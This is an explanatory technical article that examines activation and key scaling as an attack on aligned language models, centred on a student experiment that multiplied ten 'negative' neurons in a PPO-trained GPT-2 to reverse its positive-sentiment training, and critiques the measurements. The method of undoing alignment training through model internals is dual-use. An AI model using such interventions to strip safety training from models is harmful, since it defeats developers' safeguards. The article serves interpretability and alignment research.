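# Activation scaling as an attack on aligned language models

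## Neurons, reward training and access to a model's internals

Activation scaling changes what a language model writes without retraining it. Someone picks a few of the numbers that the model computes while predicting the next word and multiplies them by a constant before the computation continues. Researchers have used it to study alignment training, the stage after pretraining in which developers make some outputs more likely and others rare. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write positive text, then pushed it back towards negative text by scaling a few of its neurons. Their work followed *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which had done much the same with toxic language.

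If a few multiplications undo the training, the training may have hidden the unwanted behaviour and left the mechanism for it in place. How well an experiment supports this conclusion depends on which numbers the experimenters multiplied, what they measured afterwards, and whether simply damaging the model would have given the same score.

### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

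GPT-2 takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each input token into a vector, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, a layer computes

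x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one output vector per token, and a function called softmax turns those scores, the logits, into probabilities. (Anand and Getzen describe their GPT-2 as "encoder-only". It is a decoder-only model, and nothing in their results turns on the slip.)

The experiments take place in the MLPs. An MLP consists of neurons, usually four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron has two sets of weights. Its key vector k decides how strongly it responds to the current residual stream x. Its value vector v is what it adds in return. The response is a single number, the activation:

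m = σ(k · x)

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here σ is a fixed function. In GPT-2 it is the GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron that is "off" therefore usually has a small negative activation. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which gives 36,864 value vectors, and every token gets its own weighted sum of them. Newer models such as Llama 2 compute the weight on each value vector as a product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate, but their output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

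The names "key" and "value" come from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages that end in a time range or passages about television shows. Values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value vector scored highest matched the word that followed the key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

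Two other results from that study are reasons to be careful about explanations that centre on a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

A second paper, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to one token. Let u be the output vector for token w. When a neuron adds m·v to the residual stream, the probability of w becomes

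p(w) ∝ exp(u · x) × exp(m (u · v))

The first factor is the token's value before the neuron contributes. The second is the neuron's contribution, which is above 1 if m(u · v) is positive and below 1 if it is negative. Only m varies with the text. The weights fix u · v, so ranking the whole vocabulary by it shows which tokens a neuron favours.

If u · v is 0.2 and m is 1, the neuron multiplies the token's score by e^0.2, about 1.22. Multiplying the activation by ten increases this factor to e^2, about 7.4. In general, because the factor is exponential, scaling an activation by c raises the factor to the power c, so a mild preference for gloomy words can become a strong one. The gain is relative to other tokens, since the final probabilities still have to sum to 1.

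The formula describes only the direct effect, as if the residual stream went straight from this neuron to the output. Later layers also process the neuron's contribution and may amplify or cancel it. The evidence that value vectors stand for recognisable concepts is also partial. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each value vector in GPT-2 promoted most and could tie 37% of these tokens to some concept, compared with 16% of the tokens for random vectors of similar size.

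### Reading a model and testing the reading

To find the neurons for a concept such as negativity, experimenters need a direction for it in the model's vector space, which they usually get from a linear probe. They run labelled texts through the model, average the final-layer vectors over the tokens of each text, and fit a linear classifier to separate the positive texts from the negative ones. The classifier's weight vector W is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the negative texts. They then compare W with each neuron's value vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and keep the neurons with the highest similarity. Lee and colleagues chose their neurons this way, as did Anand and Getzen.

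The method ranks neurons by cosine similarity, which ignores how long a value vector is and how often its neuron is active, so a neuron can rank high and hardly ever contribute. The comparison also assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer 7 as in the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that representations drift from layer to layer. They also repeat a warning from earlier work on probes that a classifier can rely on features the model does not use. Even a good probe therefore shows only that the information is present, and an intervention is needed to show that it has any effect.

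The logit lens reads the residual stream more directly. One takes the vector at an intermediate layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the output step as if the model had finished:

LogitLens(x) = LayerNorm(x) · U

where U holds the output vectors of all the tokens. The result is a next-word prediction for every layer, and one can plot how the probability of, say, a swear word grows with depth before and after alignment training. Belrose and colleagues report that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 and badly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M the top prediction was often just the input token again, in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers (for comparison, a small and a large model of the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure). They corrected for this by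 training a small adjustment for each layer, the "tuned lens". The GPT-2 experiments used the plain version, on the family of models where it is most defensible.

Activation patching is a causal test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another run; the literature also calls it causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give a standard example with three runs:

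1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component with its saved value from the first.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda also showed how much the result can depend on the choice of second run. In GPT-2 XL, earlier researchers had taken a peak in the middle layers to mark where factual recall happens. That peak was two to five times higher when the experimenters scrambled the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in another landmark.

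Researchers can also patch activations between two models with the same architecture. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took an unaligned model, set chosen neurons to their average activations in its aligned counterpart, and measured how much of the alignment effect appeared. Patching estimates how much those neurons contributed to a behaviour's disappearance, while scaling shows that certain neurons can bring the behaviour back, so the two results needn't agree.

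### Training with rewards and preferences

A pretrained model imitates its training text, including the toxic and gloomy parts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes it towards text that people prefer. In the usual version, people compare pairs of model outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher reward. Anand and Getzen kept the reinforcement learning step but replaced the human feedback with a ready-made sentiment classifier. This makes their experiment simpler to study but less like the way companies train chat models.

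The algorithm they used is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The model writes some texts, the reward function scores them, and an estimate called the advantage, A, says how much better or worse each text did than expected. Let r be the probability of a text under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

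where "clip" holds r inside a narrow band. Take ε = 0.2 and a text that did well. Making it more likely improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, and beyond that there's nothing more to gain. For a text that did badly the incentive stops once r has fallen to 0.8. So each update is small. But the clip compares the model only with its immediate predecessor, and many small steps in one direction can add up to a long way.

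The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is there to keep the total distance down. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they are identical. During training the algorithm subtracts from each text's reward a multiple of

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives to text y and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. A text that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3 times the penalty weight. Lee and colleagues conjecture that this term explains why fine-tuned weights stay so close to their old values. That seems plausible, though the link is indirect: the penalty is a function of output probabilities and puts no price on weights as such. What it does reward is leaving alone whatever the reward doesn't touch. Nothing in it favours erasing an ability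 over making that ability rarely active.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops both the reward model and the sampling. It works from a fixed dataset in which each prompt has a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

where σ now stands for the logistic function and all the probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The loss falls when the preferred text gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than the rejected text does. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, and so holds the model nearer to where it started. The frozen copy plays the part here that the KL penalty plays in PPO. This is one reason to expect that the two algorithms might leave similar traces inside a model, but the shared anchor doesn't guarantee it.

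### Four interventions and who can make them

There are several ways to change an aligned model's behaviour from the inside, and papers sometimes describe them as if they were interchangeable.

| Intervention | What changes | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling an activation by c | m becomes c·m | An extra (c − 1)·m·v, close to nothing where the neuron is off |
| Scaling a key vector by c | k becomes c·k, a permanent edit to a weight | The neuron adds roughly c times as much where it was already clearly on |
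| Adding a steering vector s | x becomes x + αs | The same push for every prompt |
| Further training | Many weights at once | Depends on the new training data |

Scaling a neuron's activation by ten and scaling its key by ten would have the same effect with ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. With GPT-2's GELU, the effects differ. A neuron with k · x = −0.5 has an activation of about −0.15. Scaling the activation gives −1.5, so the neuron now pushes noticeably away from the concept its value vector stands for, whereas scaling the key gives σ(−5), which is practically zero. The two methods agree fairly well for neurons that are already on. At k · x = 1, scaling the activation gives 8.4 and scaling the key gives 10.

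Biases complicate this further. Most of these papers leave them out of their formulas, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the activation as σ(k · x + b), where b is a constant for each neuron. If b is negative, it can keep a neuron off even when k · x is positive. Scaling k but not b can then switch the neuron on. For example, if k · x = 0.5 and b = −1, scaling k by ten raises the input to σ from −0.5 to 4. Without the bias, key scaling couldn't do this, because a positive multiplier never changes the sign of k · x. Scaling the key vectors by ten may therefore amplify one neuron that was already on and switch on another that was off.

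A steering vector is less specific. For example, Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their toxicity probe from the final layer at every token, whether or not the text was likely to become toxic. Further training is the least specific of the four and often the easiest. Lee and colleagues cite reports that as few as 100 training examples can undo a model's alignment.

The first three need white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine has this access. Someone using a chat service can influence activations only by finding prompts that produce them. Anand and Getzen say that their method requires the weights. It would be pointless as an attack on GPT-2, since anyone who wants the unaligned model can download it. The experiment is interesting for what it reveals about the training, and should be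 judged on that basis.

### Measuring what comes back

An intervention that moves a score may have reversed all of the alignment training or a small part of it. The restored share puts a number on this:

restored share = (score after intervention − aligned score) / (original score − aligned score)

A restored share of 0 means the intervention did not change the average score, and 1 means it returned the average to its value before alignment training. Zhang and Nanda normalise patching results in the same way, with the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1. Suppose a model's texts average 0.3 for positivity before training and 0.8 after, and an intervention lowers the average to 0.55. The restored share is −0.25 / −0.5, or one half. The share can exceed 1 if the intervention moves the score past its original value, and it becomes unreliable when alignment training changed the score only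 slightly, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The restored share can also be badly misleading when the intervention breaks the model. If scaling makes the model produce incoherent text, the sentiment classifier might score that text 0.5 because it has no clear sentiment. The formula would then give a restored share of 60%, even though none of the original behaviour has returned. The restored share should therefore be reported with a measure of fluency.

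The usual one is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average log probability of each actual next token )

Researchers compute perplexity on ordinary human-written text, often a set of Wikipedia articles called Wikitext-2. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Some papers report the logarithm instead. Yang and colleagues give 3.08 for the medium-sized GPT-2, which is the same result as the 21.7 in Lee and colleagues' paper.

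An early experiment by Geva and colleagues in 2022 shows why changes in perplexity should be reported alongside changes in toxicity. They fixed the activations of ten value vectors in GPT-2 that favour words such as "safe" and "thank" at 3, a high value. The share of toxic completions on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the typical probability the model gave to the right next word fell from about 4.6% to 4.0%. They considered this increase in perplexity small, and it is for a demonstration, but it means the ten neurons changed more than toxicity.

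Perplexity on Wikipedia text can also miss damage to the model's answers to the test prompts. Neurons that respond to insults or bad film reviews may be nearly inactive on an encyclopedia article, so multiplying their activations by ten could leave perplexity almost unchanged even if those answers have become garbled. Lee and colleagues add an F1 score, which measures the token overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations. This score is based on generated text, but the prompts again come from Wikipedia. One has to check the outputs on the same prompts that produced the sentiment score to tell whether an intervention has restored fluent negative writing or only produced garbled text.

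## What PPO changed in a GPT-2 trained to be positive

Anand and Getzen ran their experiment in spring 2024 as a course project at Brown University. They started with a GPT-2 already trained to write film reviews on the Large Movie Review Dataset, which contains 50,000 strongly positive or negative IMDb reviews. They then used PPO to make its text more positive, running the training on trlx, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. The reward came from DistilBERT, a small language model that had been trained to classify IMDb reviews by sentiment. On held-out prompts, the mean sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80, where 1 is fully positive.

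### A classifier in place of human judges

The training used an RLHF algorithm, but a DistilBERT sentiment classifier rated the model's outputs instead of people. People contributed only the labelled reviews that DistilBERT had learned from beforehand, so "reinforcement learning from a sentiment classifier" would be a more exact name than RLHF.

The project page, *hacking-gpt*, lists DistilBERT, the classifier used for the rewards, as the evaluation metric too. Part of the rise could therefore come from phrases that this classifier scores highly but that don't sound more positive to a reader. A second classifier or human ratings would have helped settle this. The starting score of 0.27 is also low for a model trained on both kinds of review. The held-out prompts may have tended to be negative, since Anand and Getzen say that for one of their later comparisons they used prompts that had produced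 negative responses.

The settings on the project page suggest that the KL penalty did little to keep the model close to the original GPT-2. PPO ran with a clip range of 0.2, up to 40 new tokens per text, and a KL coefficient that started at 0.001. Suppose training makes each of the 40 tokens in a text twice as likely as before. The log ratio is then 40 × 0.69, or about 28, and the penalty at the starting coefficient is 0.028. If the reward is the classifier's probability that a text is positive, changing a text from clearly negative to clearly positive raises the reward by nearly 1. So if the weights turn out to have changed very little, the KL penalty is probably not the reason.

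### Ten neurons for negativity

Anand and Getzen fitted their linear probe to IMDb reviews and worked with the ten value vectors closest to its direction. They list six of them, with the tokens that each promotes most:

| Layer | Neuron | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2360 | unus, disastrous, deteriorated |
| 7 | 2394 | useless, mediocre, worthless |
| 7 | 2464 | fail, Fail, Wrong |
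| 8 | 2635 | bad, horrendous, problematic |
| 9 | 484 | insufficientlessness, inability, incorrect |
| 9 | 3047 | negligible, diminished, fewer |

Some of these fit a bad film review better than others. "Useless, mediocre, worthless" fits well, but "negligible, diminished, fewer" is mostly about small amounts, and a neuron that promotes "Wrong" could have several functions. The project page also says these neurons "consistently activated for negative concepts". The ranking doesn't show that, because it uses only value vectors, and what activates a neuron depends on its key vector.

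Most of the negative value vectors were in the second half of the network. The method may partly explain this, since an early neuron involved in sentiment could match a last-layer direction poorly and be left out.

### Weights that barely moved

After PPO, almost all the weight vectors that Anand and Getzen compared had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original versions. That sounds like no change at all, but it's easier to judge as an angle or a percentage. The angle whose cosine is 0.9998 is about 1.1 degrees. If a vector w keeps its length while turning by an angle θ to become w′, then

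|w′ − w| / |w| = √( 2(1 − cos θ) ) = √0.0004 = 0.02

so the change is 2% of the vector's length. Since 0.9998 is the lower limit for almost all of the vectors, many of them probably turned less. In further runs that let PPO change only two or four layers, most similarities were slightly lower but still well over 0.9995, which corresponds to 1.8 degrees or about 3%.

However, cosine similarity would still be 1 if every weight had doubled. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) therefore pairs it with the size of the difference divided by the size of the original matrix. Anand and Getzen report only the cosine, so the 2% depends on lengths having stayed about the same, which seems likely after a short fine-tuning run. A smaller worry is that their paper presents the result as one for the whole model, but the comparison code on the project page covers only the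 last two layers, 10 and 11. All six neurons in the table above are in layers 6 to 9.

Anand and Getzen were surprised that such small changes to the weights could change the model's tone so much. Geometry helps explain it. In 768 dimensions, two vectors are usually close to perpendicular. Suppose the cosine between a key vector k and the residual stream x is 0.1, so that k · x = 0.1|k||x|. A change to k that is 2% of its length and points along x adds 0.02|k||x|, which raises the neuron's input by a fifth. Training tends to produce changes of this kind because the gradient for a key vector is a weighted sum of the inputs the neuron received, and it can make them in thousands of neurons at once.

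The negative value vectors of all six neurons in the table also kept the same top three tokens in the same order after PPO. One would expect this from the weight comparison alone. If a value vector changes by 2% in a random direction, a token's score u · v typically shifts by less than a thousandth of |u||v|, which is far too little to reorder tokens whose scores are clearly separated.

Anand and Getzen conclude from these results that PPO learned a "wrapper" around the model, similar to the "offset" that Lee and colleagues proposed for DPO, and left the negative material in place. They expected this because PPO's objective is clipped, but clipping limits only individual updates, so it can't be the whole explanation.

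### Quieter words, louder neurons

If the weights hardly changed, the difference should show up in what the model computes. Anand and Getzen used the logit lens to follow negative words through the layers and found them weaker after PPO. When PPO trained all the layers, the drop appeared throughout the network, not just near the end. Their plot shows a single swear word, a rough stand-in for negative sentiment in film reviews, but they describe the trend as common. On the project page, they also say that the model still computes negative concepts and then suppresses them as information flows through it. The lens can't show this, because a low reading could mean either that later components cancelled the negative contribution or that nothing added it.

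A direct comparison of the ten negative neurons' activations before and after PPO also showed that some had increased. A wrapper that works by avoiding these neurons should have lowered all ten.

Anand and Getzen suggest that the selection of neurons involved some randomness, and point out that negative words still became weaker overall. The ranking isn't random once the probe is fixed, but they may mean that some of the ten neurons contributed little to negative reviews, so lowering their activations would have done little to increase the reward. A more mundane possibility is that the increases come from the shape of the GELU. If a neuron's input rises from −0.5 to −0.1, its activation rises from about −0.15 to −0.05. Subtracting the old activation from the new one gives an increase, even though the neuron was off both times.

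Neither explanation supports the idea that PPO made the model positive by turning down these particular neurons. PPO could instead have strengthened positive words, changed what attention carries between tokens, or made small adjustments almost everywhere. Activation patching could have tested the idea by giving the original model the ten activations from the PPO version and measuring how much more positive its text became. Anand and Getzen report no such test, and say this result left them unsure whether multiplying the neurons' activations by ten would work.

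### Two other looks inside sentiment-trained models

A blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the same kind of training in the opposite direction. The post used trlx to train a GPT-2 that wrote film reviews to write negative ones, with the classifier's probability of "negative" as the reward. After the prompt "This movie was really", the original model gave "bad" and "good" similar probabilities. The logit for "bad" was 0.09 lower than for "good", which makes "bad" about 0.9 times as likely. After training, it was 2.02 higher, which makes "bad" about 7.5 times as likely.

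By default, trlx froze all but the last two layers, so the two models were identical up to layer 10. Within the trained layers, the MLP of layer 10 had the largest effect on the choice between the two words. Two of that layer's 12 attention heads, which work in parallel, also behaved quite differently after training. When the author copied only these two heads' activations from the trained model into the original, the original switched from "good" to "bad".

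This result comes from only one prompt and one pair of words, and freezing layers determined in advance which ones could differ. It is still relevant to the GPT-2 trained to be positive. PPO can change the tone of a review while leaving the weights of every neuron in layers 6 to 9 unchanged, so the survival of those weights is not evidence of a failed attempt to remove them. The search for negative neurons also covers only the MLPs, so a list of value vectors will leave out any changes in the attention heads.

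*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., NeurIPS 2024) came closer to using human feedback, because its reward was based on people's ratings of single words, though not of anything the models wrote. It also used PPO on openings from IMDb reviews, with three models of 70 to 160 million parameters. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that were each rated by ten people from −4 to +4. A text's reward was the sum of its words' average ratings, scaled down and capped.

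The researchers measured how much each MLP layer changed during training and studied the five that changed most, which were mostly deeper layers. To make the activations easier to interpret, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a small number of active features from a larger set. A probe then used these features to estimate how much reward the model had learned to associate with each word.

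The probe got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but it was poor at ranking words by strength. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.093 for the best model and 0.023 for the worst. Marks and colleagues think the training may not have taught the models such fine distinctions, though the probe could also be the cause.

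Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 pick out the features that looked relevant to the sentiment task, then set those features to zero. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So features whose descriptions fit the task accounted for little of the rewarded behaviour. The same could be true of neurons that promote words that fit the task.

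### How far reinforcement learning moves larger models

A two-per-cent change in a small GPT-2 might be a quirk of one short training run. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much reinforcement learning changes much larger models. Most of these models were trained to solve maths or coding problems, with a program checking the answers. That task differs from sentiment training, but the algorithms are PPO or closely related to it.

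*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training and counted the weights that had stayed the same. Most weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO), including 80.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Few did after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the layers. When the team retrained two models and let only those weights change, they got almost the same models.

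Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001, whatever its size. These models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Using a test that accounts for this, Zhu and colleagues found lower shares of unchanged weights on a newer set of models, but still a clear difference from supervised training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance again and found some overlap between the two kinds of training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports hardly any unchanged weights in versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3, however they were trained.

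| Measurement | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 47–86% | 2–60% |
| *How and Why LLMs Generalize* | about 2% | about 2% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from rounding, because weights counted as unchanged have often changed by too little to store. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% are the same after the step once rounded to bfloat16. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up. For a weight of 0.02 that is 0.00008, while a typical step at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, so it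 takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The size of the change better matches what Anand and Getzen measured. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives figures for two models, each trained once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, with the same amount of data and number of steps. Reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.14% in both models, while supervised fine-tuning changed them by 0.35% in one and 0.94% in the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the change at about 0.1% in a 14-billion-parameter model. If these figures are ratios of vector lengths, even the largest implies a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

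By that standard, PPO's change to GPT-2's weights was not unusually small. The weights may have moved further than those of the large models, and a similarity of 0.9998 is also compatible with ordinary supervised training, which is not usually described as a wrapper. A small change in the weights shows that most of the old model is still there, but not whether a particular behaviour is.

Researchers still disagree about why so many weights stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% were unchanged in a model trained with a KL penalty and 68.8% in one trained without it, so the penalty made almost no difference. They attribute the unchanged weights mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. When DPO used unfamiliar text, only about 7% of weights stayed the same. Miahi and Belilovsky point to the low learning rates that reinforcement learning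 needs to remain stable. Either explanation could apply to the GPT-2 experiment, where the model had already learned from IMDb reviews and PPO trained it on its own outputs.

Separate training runs also seem to produce different solutions. Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed and found that about 60% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But when Wu and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained models, the changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. So a detailed account of one PPO model may not apply to another, even if both start from the same GPT-2.

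Researchers also disagree on whether reinforcement learning changes a model in a distinctive way. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes a 7-billion-parameter PPO model, concludes that its effects on the weights are essentially identical to those of supervised training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that internal representations shift much less under reinforcement learning. The comparison of representations is more relevant to the positive GPT-2. Anand and Getzen could have fitted a new sentiment probe to the PPO model and checked whether its direction still matched the old probe's, but they report only the probe they used to choose the neurons.

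## Multiplying the negative neurons by ten

Anand and Getzen tested whether the PPO-trained GPT-2 could still write negative reviews. They took the neurons whose value vectors their probe had ranked as most negative and multiplied those neurons' key vectors by ten, without further training. The mean sentiment score on the held-out prompts fell from 0.80 to 0.43, and they conclude that they "effectively jailbroke the model".

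They call these the "top k" neurons but don't give k for this experiment. They probably used ten, as they did when comparing activations before and after PPO. That would be 0.03% of the model's MLP neurons.

The original model had scored 0.27, so the restored share is

(0.43 − 0.80) / (0.27 − 0.80) = 0.37 / 0.53 ≈ 0.70

Scaling the keys reversed about 70% of PPO's effect on the average score, bringing it to 0.43. The project page, *hacking-gpt*, describes this as "back to negative!". The average is below the midpoint of the scale, but it is still 0.16 above the original model's.

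### One neuron, step by step

GPT-2's activation function multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here z is k · x, with the bias left out, so multiplying the key by ten multiplies z by ten.

Suppose the model is partway through a lukewarm review and one of the negative neurons has an input of 0.5. The GELU multiplies this input by Φ(0.5), which is 0.69, so the activation is 0.35. After scaling, the input is 5, Φ(5) is practically 1, and the activation is 5.0. The activation grows more than fourteenfold, rather than tenfold, because the GELU passes on only 69% of the small input and nearly all of the large one. For any positive input z, the gain is 10 · Φ(10z)/Φ(z), which is between 10 and about 17.

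Suppose this neuron promotes the word "worthless", and the product of the value vector with the word's output vector is 1. Before the scaling, the neuron directly multiplied the word's odds by e^0.35, or about 1.4. It now multiplies them by e^5, or about 148, so the odds are roughly 105 times higher. If the neuron affected no other word, the chance of "worthless" coming next would rise from 1% to about 51%. In practice the neuron promotes many related words, which would share the gain.

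The real effect is probably much smaller, because GPT-2 divides the residual stream by its spread (layer normalization) before the output step. If that spread were 10, the neuron would add 0.5 to the word's logit instead of 5, and the factor would be 1.6. The two to five layers after each listed neuron can change the effect further.

A small change in word probabilities at each step can still change a whole review. In the settings on the project page, the model writes up to 40 new tokens and samples from the full vocabulary, including unlikely words. Suppose scaling raises the combined probability of strongly negative words from 0.1% to 2% at every position. The chance that a 40-token text contains at least one of them rises from 4% to 55%. Each word also affects the ones after it, so an early "worthless" can make the rest of the review negative.

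### Neurons that are off

Scaling works differently on a neuron with a negative input. An input of −0.1 gives an activation of −0.05. Multiplying the input by ten makes it −1 and the activation −0.16. The neuron is still off, and its factor on "worthless" drops slightly, from 0.95 to 0.85. The GELU never goes below −0.17, so a negative input can only reduce the factor by a small amount. For inputs below about −0.2, scaling brings the activation closer to zero.

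Lee and colleagues define a neuron's activation region as the set of residual-stream vectors that give it a positive activation. Without a bias, multiplying the key k by ten leaves that set unchanged and only increases the neuron's output inside it. This conflicts with Anand and Getzen's explanation of their result, which is that scaling the keys increases "the regions that elicit negative sentiment", an idea they take from Lee and colleagues.

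If a neuron's bias is negative, scaling its key can switch it on, so the region where it is active grows. If the bias is positive, the region shrinks. With a bias of 1, for example, the neuron is on when k · x is above −1 before scaling, but only when it is above −0.1 afterwards. So the explanation can hold for neurons with negative biases but fails for the others. Looking up the biases of the scaled neurons would show which case applies, but Anand and Getzen don't report them.

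The effect of the scaling also depends on how often the negative neurons are active. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium had a negative average activation on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. If the negative neurons in the smaller model are similar, the scaling does little at most positions, and the drop from 0.80 to 0.43 comes mainly from the minority of positions where one of them is clearly active. The intervention would then be fairly selective. Its effect at those positions would also be large, so the text would be most likely to break down there.

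### Scaling the key or the activation

Anand and Getzen first suggest multiplying the activations themselves, then describe an experiment on the keys. *hacking-gpt* calls the experiment an "activation scaling attack" and gives a code sketch that multiplies the output of a layer's MLP. The table compares the two interventions for several inputs:

| Input z | Activation before | Key × 10 | Activation × 10 |
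|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −1.59 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 5.00 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

At an input of 0.5, activation scaling gives "worthless" a factor of about 32, compared with 148 for key scaling. The difference is larger at an input of −1, where key scaling brings the neuron's activation close to zero, while activation scaling makes "worthless" five times less likely than it would be without the neuron. In a cheerful review, where most of the negative neurons have inputs below zero, multiplying their activations by ten would push the model towards even more positive text. The two versions could therefore give quite different scores. The paper's wording implies that 0.43 comes from scaling the keys.

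The code sketch doesn't settle the matter, because it wouldn't run as printed. It multiplies entries in the output of the whole MLP, a list of 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The neurons' activations are a different list, with 3,072 entries, from an earlier step of the same layer. Five of the six listed neurons, including neuron 2394, have numbers too high for a list of 768. For the sixth, neuron 484, the code would multiply the 484th coordinate of the layer's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes. The sketch is presumably a simplification for the web page; according to the page, the complete code is on GitHub.

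### What an average of 0.43 can hide

Anand and Getzen plot how the sentiment scores were distributed before and after PPO, but they show no such plot after scaling and print none of the texts. Very different sets of reviews could average 0.43:

- 57% of the texts are clearly negative and 43% clearly positive.
- Every text is bland or confused and scores about 0.43.
- 54% of the texts still average 0.80, and the other 46% have collapsed into strings such as "worthless useless worthless", which the classifier scores near zero.

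In the first case the model has gone back to writing negative reviews, at least some of the time, and in the third it is broken. Collapse is a realistic possibility because the scaled neurons favour the same few words whenever they are on. EleutherAI's *trlx exploratory analysis*, the blog post on a GPT-2 trained to write negative reviews, notes that without a KL penalty such training often produces gibberish that satisfies the reward model. A sentiment classifier can rate ungrammatical text as negative because it contains words like "worthless", so a confident score is no evidence that the text is readable.

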